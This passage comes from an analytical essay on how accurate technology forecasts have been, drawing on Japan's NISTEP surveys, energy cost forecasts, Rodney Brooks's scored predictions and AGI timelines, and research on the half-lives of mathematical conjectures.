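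*The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), scores the 1971 and 1976 surveys in detail. NISTEP gave the old topics to committees of specialists, who classed each as realised, partly realised or unrealised by 1996. Of the 588 topics counted from the 1971 survey, 26 percent had been realised in full and 64 percent at least in part. For 549 topics from the 1976 survey, the figures were 21 and 63 percent.

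Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reported that about 70 percent of topics in the first five surveys combined, up to 1992, had been at least partly realised. In the most recent scoring, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the Institute for Future Engineering also arrived at about 70 percent, for 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Its researchers searched press releases and news reports for evidence and sent doubtful topics to a network of experts, and specialists made the final decisions. The set included 147 topics from the 1992 survey that an earlier panel had classed as unrealised, so it was somewhat harder than a fresh one.

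The committees judged only whether a topic had come true by the time they met, so 70 percent is not the share of forecasts that got the date right. A technology that experts expected in 1980 counts as realised even if it arrived in 1995. NISTEP also left out topics that were neither due nor realised by 1996. Including them lowers the share of 1971 topics that were at least partly realised from 64 to 58 percent, and the 1976 share from 63 to 53 percent.

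NISTEP's results by forecast date are more informative. They cover all 644 topics from 1971:

| Median forecast in 1971 | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 or earlier | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

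The experts were good at putting the topics in order but much worse at predicting dates. The topics they expected soonest were the most likely to have arrived, and the share that had arrived drops almost steadily down the table. Only 37 percent of the topics forecast for 1981 to 1985 had come true in full, even though at least eleven years had passed since the forecast dates.

### How much depends on the scorer

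How accurate the experts look depends largely on whether partly realised topics count as having happened. Someone who said in 1971 that nothing on Japan's list would happen by 1996 would have been right on 77 percent of the topics if only full realisation counts, but on only 42 percent if partial realisation is enough.

Vague wording also raises the "partly realised" score. NISTEP's committees put a topic in that class whenever it contained an expression with no number attached, such as an adjective describing performance, and its realisation was open to interpretation. A vague forecast could therefore get partial credit where a precise but wrong one would get none. One topic in the 1992 survey was that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016, and Yokoo's list of early arrivals includes it as partly realised by the end of 2009.

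Different judges can also disagree about the same survey. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) includes a 1994 assessment in which only 16 percent of the topics from the second survey were still unrealised. Two years later, NISTEP's committees put the figure at 37 percent. The unrealised share shouldn't normally rise over time, so either NISTEP's committees were stricter or they were counting a different set of topics.

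In the same study, the share of topics fully realised after about 20 years fell from 28 percent for the first survey to 10 percent for the fifth. This doesn't show that Japanese experts got worse, because the mix of topics also changed. In the first survey, 24 percent of the topics had short-term forecasts, but in the fifth fewer than 2 percent did. The later surveys also had more topics about scientific understanding or widespread use, and it is hard to decide when a technology's use has become widespread.

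The problem is worst when forecasters grade themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78 percent of his predictions were exactly right and 3 percent wrong, according to the futurist Andy Hines. The blogger Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions and put their accuracy at 7 percent. The two may not have graded the same predictions, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

### Late arrivals and early ones

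An event can happen later than experts forecast, or never, or it can happen when they thought it was still far off. Both kinds of error can be counted from NISTEP's tables, because some topics were forecast to happen before the committees met and others were not. The counts below are approximate, since they come from rounded percentages.

| | 1971 survey | 1976 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Topics forecast for 1995 or earlier | 560 | 471 |
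| Of these, not even partly realised by 1996 | 204 (36%) | 175 (37%) |
| Topics forecast for 1996 or later | 84 | 185 |
| Of these, at least partly realised by 1996 | 20 (24%) | 49 (26%) |

In the two surveys together, about 379 topics were overdue and about 69 had arrived early, so late arrivals were more than five times as common. Much of that difference arises because experts gave most topics an early date, so more topics could be late than early. Of the topics already due, 37 percent were overdue, and of those not yet due, 26 percent had arrived early. If we count only full realisation, about three-quarters of the topics already due had not arrived, while only about 6 percent of those not yet due had. Lateness is more common under either rule, but how much more depends on how strictly the judges assess arrival.

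The count also doesn't identify some early arrivals as early. A technology that experts forecast for 1990 but that appeared in 1980 would be counted only as realised. Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare expected and actual years because it is often difficult to say exactly when a forecast came true.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied a broader set of forecasts from private and public organisations and found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time to an event as to underestimate it. This seems to conflict with the Japanese results, but it may not if the comparison left out forecasts of events that hadn't happened yet. Suppose the dates of 100 forecasts have passed, and that 30 of the events came early, 30 came late and 40 haven't come at all. Counting only the 60 events that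 happened, forecasters overestimated and underestimated the time equally often, even though 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic.

In Japan's surveys, experts have for decades predicted that some advances were about the same number of years away. In 1976 they expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on which panel answered. In the ninth survey, completed in 2010, they expected a drug for this to reach general clinical use by 2032. Yokoo notes that the forecasts for this topic usually fall 15 to 20 years after the survey. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in predictions of human-level AI.

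Early arrivals were concentrated in biology and medicine. Of the 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey forecast for after 2009, 29 had been at least partly realised when they were assessed at the end of that year. Only one or two topics each in energy and space came early. Yokoo thinks experts may assume that anything in the life sciences takes a long time. But the thirteen topics across all fields that came more than five years early were only partly realised, so generous marking may explain some of the difference.

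NISTEP's list of early arrivals has the same weakness. In 1976 the panel expected data from uncrewed probes around Uranus, Neptune, Pluto and beyond the solar system by 1999. Voyager 2 passed Uranus in 1986 and Neptune in 1989, so the list includes this topic. But no spacecraft reached Pluto until 2015, sixteen years after the forecast date.

Dolly the sheep is a clearer example. In the survey published in 1997, experts forecast that livestock would first be cloned from a body cell in 2015. They answered just before the Roslin Institute announced Dolly in February 1997, and she may already have been alive. The 1971 panel had forecast 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals, which was closer even though the panel had 25 years less information. Failures such as McGrath and Solter's may have discouraged biologists in the meantime.

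Yokoo blames the Delphi method for this sort of miss. If 17 of 20 experts think something is 20 years away and three think it is two years away, the median is 20 years. Some of the three will probably move towards that answer when they see it. A Delphi survey is therefore likely to hide the forecasts of the people who know about an approaching breakthrough.

### Topics that experts thought would never come

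Respondents to Japan's surveys could also answer that a topic "will not be realized". At least 30 percent of them did so for 72 topics in 1971 and for 20 in 1976. These topics are the closest that any of these studies comes to a fair sample of impossibility statements, because NISTEP applied the 30 percent threshold to every topic, whatever its outcome. They are not quite impossibility statements, because the experts were anonymous and up to 70 percent of them may have disagreed.

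By 1996, 81 percent of the 72 topics from 1971 and 90 percent of the 20 from 1976 had not come true even in part. That is about 76 of the 92 topics, and only about two had been fully realised. The median gap for the 1971 group is therefore more than 25 years, compared with 17 years for the six famous reversals from Comte to Dolly.

Lenient scoring can't explain this result, because lenient judges would have counted more of the doubted topics as realised. The lack of probabilities from the experts matters less than having a baseline, which the rest of the survey provides. About 58 percent of all the 1971 topics had come at least partly true, compared with 19 percent of the doubted ones, so the doubters evidently knew something. However, the figure for topics forecast for 2001 or later was only 22 percent. An answer of "never" from a substantial minority was therefore about as strong a sign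 that a topic would not be realised as a median forecast 30 years away.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay as they were did not do significantly better or worse than predictions of change. People with general technical knowledge were at best slightly more accurate than others, and specialists had no advantage in their own subjects.

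Wise's result doesn't contradict the Japanese one, because predicting the status quo is different from calling something impossible and his forecasters included non-experts. Newcomb wrote in the period Wise studied, and Wise's results give no reason to think that pessimists of that time were especially reliable. Neither study can test Brooks's "centuries". Japan's experts looked only 30 years ahead, and two decades or so is too short to show whether "never" was right.

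### What the lists leave out

An expert can also fail to foresee a technology. Scorers usually miss this error because they start from the list of forecasts and check what became of each one. To count the omissions, they would need a second list of important technologies that did arrive, compiled without looking at the forecasts.

The internet shows how hard it is to say whether a survey left something out. The word does not appear in the early Japanese surveys, as Yokoo notes, but many of the internet's services do. In 1971 experts forecast a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. They were roughly right about the uses but too optimistic about the dates. In 1987 they forecast that electronic newspapers would be in wide use by 2001, with the pages broadcast by satellite or ground transmitters and scrambled for non-subscribers.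 The assessors classed this forecast as unrealised for lack of need, although people did come to read newspapers on screens, through the internet.

Something similar happened to a forecast that ISDN, an international network of digital telephone lines, would cover nearly every country by 2004. The assessors blamed its failure on an alternative technology. According to Yokoo, they gave that reason for about 30 percent of the unrealised topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. In such cases experts were too optimistic about the listed technology because they underestimated, or hadn't thought of, its replacement. The score reflects only their excessive optimism about the listed technology, not their misjudgment of the replacement.

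Yes-or-no scoring also hides cases in which a technology exceeded expectations. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts, but it would have been scored as correct even if computers had spread half as far. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) finds the same mixture in American forecasts about factories. Systems for integrating production fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while in the 1990s manufacturers took up the internet much faster than forecasters had expected. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that technology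 forecasts are usually far too optimistic, but gives computers and mobile phones as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors.

### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of a number avoid this problem, since the true value can fall on either side. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from experts, whom researchers had asked for their best guess and a range. For the others, Meng and colleagues went back to various past years and calculated what two simple models would have predicted:

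- Moore's law: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year
- Wright's law: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles

As a hypothetical example of Wright's law, suppose that cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. After three doublings it is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of the original, and after five it is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A forecaster who gets the 20 percent right but expects three doublings instead of five will predict a cost more than 50 percent too high.

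The models' central forecasts were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. But both the experts and the models expected too little progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues thought the likely reason was that policies, social pressures and markets had changed the whole energy sector. In their forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with the true value too frequently outside the range they gave.

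Muehlhauser's objections hardly apply to this study. The forecasts were numerical and came with ranges, the outcome was a measured cost, and the models served as a baseline. Its weakness is that it covers only six technologies, which governments and markets pushed forward together. Because they benefited from the same policies, they are closer to one or two independent cases than to six. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers called for more research because the technologies were correlated and the work covered one particular period.

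The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz that experts may hold back because they risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that a cost will drop 80 percent in ten years. The cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. An expert with that worry would also be tempted to call a new energy source impractical, since practicality depends largely on cost.

Japanese experts made the opposite mistake about one type of solar cell. In 1987 they expected large cells of amorphous silicon, a cheap form of silicon without a regular crystal structure, to turn more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004, and the assessors of the ninth survey still classed the topic as unrealised. Meanwhile, other types of cell made solar power cheap. Experts can easily be too optimistic about one design and too pessimistic about its purpose,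 because several designs could serve that purpose and only one has to work. Forecasts about specific designs will therefore show mostly optimistic errors, while forecasts of a measure such as the cost of electricity can reveal pessimistic ones.

### Methods, horizons and fields

Of the nine forecast attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also reported evidence that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would have. Related work that Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, did for the US Department of Defense in 2012 shows the effect of method more clearly. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), methods that extended a measured trend predicted timing better than methods based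 on opinion.

This agrees with the energy study, but it is weaker evidence that experts should switch to trends. Forecasters can extend a trend only if they already have a series of measurements, so trend methods probably get the easier questions. In 1933, for example, nobody could have plotted the energy output of chain reactions. Muehlhauser also doubted that such studies show why some forecasts are better, because very few are designed in a way that allows a confident answer. The energy study is more convincing on this point because it compared experts and models on the same six technologies.

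Forecasts about computers were more accurate than others in several of these collections. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields, and about 80 percent of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with 45 percent overall. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data. In Japan's 1976 survey, 42 percent of the information topics were fully realised by 1996, twice the overall rate, compared with only 5 percent of the transport topics.

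Albright's explanation was that computing had a long, steady trend behind it. As components became cheaper and more capable, more people could afford to experiment, and their inventions created demand for still better components. Most other fields lacked such a trend, and some depended on prices that nobody could foresee. Japan's second survey came soon after the 1973 oil crisis, and its experts expected coal-based liquid fuel and other substitutes for oil. Oil prices later settled, and many of the substitutes were never worth building. Kay noted that the automated grocery store was already technically feasible in 1998, but that shoppers did not want it.

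## Brooks's dated predictions and his case for long gaps

Rodney Brooks publishes forecasts under his own name and scores them himself, whereas the experts in Japan's surveys were anonymous and committees scored their answers decades later. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. Most of the predictions concern smaller and nearer advances than volitional AI, which he had said in 2014 was centuries away, but they are a good test of how well he judges the pace of technology.

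### Why he expected centuries

The excitement about AI in 2014 came from deep learning, which trains many layers of simple artificial neurons on large numbers of examples. In his essay on Robohub, Brooks accepted that such a network could pick out pictures of cats, but he said it didn't understand what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. He also said it couldn't explain its answers or work out what would follow if one of them were false, and that it had no goals of its own.

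Brooks saw the same limits in his own products. A Roomba circles over a patch of floor for as long as its sensors pick up the sound of dirt, and he thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in use. Yet it treats a person as another obstacle. Its symbols have no connection to the things they represent, which researchers call the symbol grounding problem. They had known about the problem for decades and made little progress on it.

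Brooks argued that faster computers would not supply what AI lacked. As a comparison, he cited an aircraft that had recently landed on a branch. Computers had helped Russ Tedrake at MIT and others with the calculations, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks also doubted that a brain is a kind of computer. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard by about 2044.

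The century between the Wrights' first flight and an aeroplane landing on a branch is weak evidence that perching was hard to achieve, because for most of that time hardly anyone needed an aeroplane to perch. Brooks made a similar point about symbol grounding, saying there had been little "application demand" for it. Demand can change quickly, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1939. Aeroplanes also flew faster and carried more than birds long before one could land like a bird.

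In its January 2015 reply, MIRI called Brooks's point about computing power "entirely correct", but denied that a dangerous machine would need the qualities he listed. It argued that a system that was very good at planning could treat people as obstacles without malice, much as an invasive species drives out its competitors. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to win, and MIRI asked readers to imagine the same skill applied to the physical world. If MIRI is right, the gap that matters for safety could be much shorter than Brooks's, because it would end once a machine could plan well enough to be dangerous, even if it lacked the intentions, dexterous hands and insight into people that Brooks was waiting for.

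Brooks had good reasons to think that the learning systems of 2014 lacked something important. But as MIRI's comparison with early flight suggested, we can't derive a number of years from those reasons, because he didn't know what the missing ideas were.

### From "centuries" to 2300

For *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Ford (2018) asked leading AI figures for the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. Eighteen people answered and five declined, according to the survey chapter from the publisher Packt. The two who gave dates on the record had the earliest and latest answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029, and Brooks chose 2200. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense".

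Brooks confirmed his answer the following May in a blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He added that "in retrospect I wish I had said 2300", the year he was by then using in his talks. He gave the average of the 18 answers as 2099 and thought he might have skewed it. The other 17 answers average about 2093, so his raised the average by about six years.

The post's main argument supports a much earlier date than 2300. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before fully capable driverless cars. That puts the earliest date for AGI between 2049 and 2069. Brooks called driving "a very low bound" but did not estimate how much harder the rest of human-level intelligence would be, so only his judgement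 supports the other 230 years or more.

Even the lower figure is doubtful. A reader quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small services within five years, which would then take 30 to 50 years to spread. Brooks replied that the early services would work only in limited areas, and that Urmson still thought a car able to drive anywhere was decades away. If the reader was right, Brooks had used the time a technology takes to spread as an estimate of the time it takes to invent. The argument also depends entirely on Urmson's forecast. If AGI arrived in 2035, it could drive, and Urmson would have been wrong.

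In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (December 2020), Brooks compared deep learning to the engine that made aeroplanes possible, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He thought that a hundred years of improving AI's current basic architecture would not produce human-level intelligence, just as no amount of work on aeroplanes will get anyone to the Moon. Somebody would have to invent the equivalent of a rocket. He admitted that he held this belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. He also wrote that "we just do not know for how long" the goal will stay out of reach, a position that is easier to defend than a date of 2300.

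The same post says that his forecasts usually run ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert's. But in Ford's survey, Brooks's 182 years was at most about two and a half times as long as the longest other answer. The other 17 answers averaged about 75 years, so the longest of them was at least 75.

### How the 2018 list works

Brooks wrote each date on the list in one of three main forms:

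- NET, a *no-earlier-than prediction*: the event will not happen before the stated year
- BY: it will happen by the stated year
- NIML, "not in my lifetime": it will not happen before 2050

Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. Brooks chose the dates by looking at how far each technology had already come. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off. If only prototypes existed, he assumed it was still a long way off. If companies already sold something similar in large numbers, he thought it might arrive fairly soon, provided people wanted it.

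He tested this method on IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers had defined by 1996 and that the internet badly needed. His rules would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6's share of internet traffic ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on the type of traffic.

Brooks had less evidence for predicting when human-level intelligence would arrive. He wrote that researchers were less than 1 percent of the way there, then said he had made up that percentage. His list therefore covers smaller steps. He predicted that an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would not come in his lifetime.

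### The score in 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. He colour-codes each date as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, but does not count the dates in each category.

In the middle of the year he revised the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He settled seven more dates early and counted 19 that were still open. Counting every date separately, the list divides as follows:

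| Form | Dates on the list | Settled by mid-2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| By | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Not in my lifetime | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| A single year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 34 | 19 |

Of the 53 dates, 42 are NET ("no earlier than") or NIML ("not in my lifetime"), which a delay can't prove wrong. Brooks explained in an early review, *predictions scorecard*, that he would mark "NET 2019" as correct if the event had not happened by the end of 2018. The prediction then stays correct whether the event comes in 2019, in 2090 or never.

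Some of Brooks's successes are therefore poor forecasts. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027 ("NET 2027"). Their share was 5.3 percent in early 2022 and still under 8.5 percent in 2025. If it keeps rising by about one point a year, it will reach 30 percent in the late 2040s, and his prediction will still count as accurate. Brooks calls the 2027 date "probably wildly optimistic". He says the same of his dates for people on Mars (2032) and a permanent colony there (2036), but he expects to tick both off as "not wrong".

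A better test is the nine settled dates that a delay could have proved wrong. Three of them predicted what academics or the press would say about deep learning. The other six are about technology:

| Prediction | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A private company flies people on a suborbital flight | 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so in December 2018 |
| People reach orbit on an American rocket | 2021 | SpaceX did so in 2020 |
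| A second company does the same | 2022 | Boeing did so in June 2024 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context is in use | 2025 | Not yet, in Brooks's judgement |
| Suborbital tourist flights run more than once a week | 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights |
| AI has a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2027 | Large language models (LLMs), in 2023 |

He was right about three and too optimistic about the other three. Six dates are too few for a reliable rate, but they fit his own view that he errs towards optimism. Major executives did much worse on self-driving cars. He collected 20 predictions they were making in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and by his account none had come true.

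Scoring a prediction before its date adds little risk of error when the date is only months away and nobody has shown a working prototype. Doing so is harder to justify for the hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through tubes at very high speed. Brooks predicted that no regular service would run before 2050, and he marked himself correct 26 years early because the last company working on it had closed. He is probably right, but a new company could still start.

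Brooks marks his own predictions strictly, sometimes to his disadvantage. By 2025, commercial chatbots could already carry notes from one conversation to the next, so a more lenient judge might have marked his prediction about the conversational agent correct. Outside verdicts are of limited help because they are likely to start from his own scorecard. In January 2023, Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, which drew on a Los Angeles Times article, called most of the predictions "spot-on".

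Brooks was most surprised by how often SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times by January 2026. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this did not affect his score. He also nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin, then around $13,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, but it means his score covers only questions he felt able to answer.

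In 2025 he added five broader predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and people may well disagree about what counts as pathetic.

### What counts as a driverless taxi?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years before his date, but he did not accept that it was driverless.

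His main objection is that people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. The reliance on remote staff became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but sent so many confirmation requests to staff at once that a backlog built up. Waiting cars blocked intersections.

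In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks set three tests for an autonomous taxi. The car must have no safety driver, the public must choose the destination and pay, and people must be driving ordinary cars on the same streets. Waymo's service passes all three. Brooks did not mention remote help when he set these tests, though it affects the economics, because a company that pays staff to watch over its cars saves less by removing the driver.

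In the same post he said that passengers must be able to go anywhere an ordinary taxi would take them. That requirement gives him a better defence, since his prediction specified arbitrary drop-off points. He complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. In August 2026, one of its cars left him somewhere else even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

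In mid-2026 he relaxed his definition for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote staff, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He expects to be right under either definition, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025, planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, and would then have to expand fivefold in a year. If he relaxed the 2032 prediction in the same way, the drop-off points would be the only remaining reason not to count it as wrong by about eight years, an error that would be his clearest case of excessive pessimism.

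### The successor to deep learning

Brooks also predicted that academics would be complaining about the limits of deep learning by 2017, that the technical press would be reporting on them by 2018, and that the popular press would be saying by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. He expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and to be something researchers had already published papers about.

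Brooks counts LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT, as that next big thing. The timing fits well, since they became the centre of attention in 2023 and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules.

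It is less clear that LLMs are "beyond deep learning". Brooks explains in the January 2026 scorecard that they are built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. A reader signing as Yann raised this problem in 2018, comparing deep learning to the whole idea of a heat engine, which outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he expected only the hype around deep learning to burst, and that "a new poster child" for AI would take its place.

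On that reading, LLMs qualify. But anyone who took the original wording as a forecast that deep learning would soon reach its limits would have been badly misled, since the next big thing was a much larger deep network. Brooks was right about how quickly fashions in AI change, but that doesn't support his view that the underlying method can't go much further.

### Four time scales

Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) gives a general account of why technologies take so long. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

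| Process | How long it takes | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, about 60 years |
| Hype | About a year in his example | Advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses, from none in mid-2025 to nearly all AI advertisements a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux; self-driving cars |
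| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, air transport, shipping containers |

Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the modern type in 1960. Deep networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012, and LLMs followed about a decade later. Once a method works in the laboratory, major improvements can arrive every six months, which makes the whole field seem to move that fast.

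Deployment is slower. Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. In 1987, Brooks heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a motorway near Munich. Thirty-nine years later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's traffic.

Brooks thinks slow technologies can still be important. In an interview with Econlib (2018), he endorsed Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. For example, around 1960 people feared that computers would immediately take every job. That didn't happen, but nobody expected that 50 years later people would carry the world's knowledge in a pocket.

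These durations support "decades" much better than "centuries". Even added together, 60 years of research, 40 of deployment and 50 of economic change take 150 years to get from the first idea to a transformed economy. A first working human-level AI requires only the research stage, which took about 60 years in Brooks's longest example. It could still take centuries if it needs several new ideas and each has to wait for the one before, since four in a row at 60 years each would take 240 years. But Brooks has no way of knowing how many ideas are missing, or whether researchers could work on them at the same time.

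His examples are also few, and he chose them. The 60 years he counts for neural networks would be about five if he had started from the 2017 paper on which LLMs depend. Two rockets in his January scorecard spread much faster than his rule for hardware suggests. Falcon 9 went from its first launch to its 582nd in about 16 years. Germany developed the V-2 in the early 1940s and fired more than 3,000 in the last eight months of the war in Europe. Brooks accepts that war can speed up a technology, although he says outside events usually cause delays.

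A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, so that a technology might now take 10 years to spread instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied "You are wrong" but gave no figures. He said the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and wanted to believe in living at a special time.

He could have made a stronger argument from censored cases, which here are technologies that are still spreading. Any technology that appeared in 2010 and is already commonplace took at most 16 years to spread, while slower ones from that year are still unfinished. Someone who compares only finished cases will therefore find that recent technologies spread faster than old ones, even if the actual speed hasn't changed.

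## How long hard problems stay unsolved

Brooks worked out his time scales from a few technologies he chose himself. Other researchers have compiled larger collections of unsolved problems and technological trends. These help to estimate a hard problem's hazard rate, or yearly chance of being solved, though they can't show how often experts are wrong. An expert who says something is centuries away is in effect claiming that its hazard rate is very low.

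### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. Pierre de Fermat stated his "last theorem" in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. Conjectures are convenient to study because we usually know when they were proposed and when they were settled, and because a correct proof both provides the idea and demonstrates that it works.

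In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI, listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) fits a curve to the results, using the Kaplan–Meier estimator to include conjectures that are still open. The curve has a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after they were proposed, and a quarter after 234 years.

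A curve of this shape has a constant hazard rate:

annual chance = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170

At a constant rate, a conjecture that has stood for three centuries is as likely to fall next year as one from last week.

Hisano and Sornette had already done a similar study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. Their best estimate was that an open conjecture has a constant 1 percent chance of being settled each year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The two studies probably share many conjectures, so they don't confirm each other independently. Hisano and Sornette also found that curves without a constant rate fitted their data about as well.

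Hisano and Sornette used their rate to forecast the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. An article in *New Scientist* had used 18 solved problems to put the chance of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50 percent, and readers objected that it had left out unsolved ones. Hisano and Sornette lowered the figure to 41 percent, which still looks too high. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, and at 1 percent a year the chance of a solution within the 53 years to 2024 is 41 percent. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution when they wrote, and the same rate gives only an 11 percent chance for the remaining twelve. They say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, so the match between their figure and the 53-year calculation may be a coincidence. The problem was still unsolved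 at the end of 2024.

Neither half-life is a reliable guide to technology. Bergal points out that people may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which would make the estimate too short, and that especially hard conjectures are more likely to become famous, which would make it too long. Conjectures solved within a month rarely get their own Wikipedia pages, and Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list lacked many that had lasted between a few years and a few decades.

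Mathematicians also need little equipment, so the time a conjecture stays open is closer to the wait for an idea than to the wait for a working machine. Szilard's idea needed a suitable element, and then tons of uranium and graphite, before it became a reactor. Problems could also get on the list without anyone calling them impossible, and most people who propose a conjecture expect that somebody will prove it.

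### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts also studied how often a technology improves far faster than its past record would suggest. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the researchers would record a 95-year jump.

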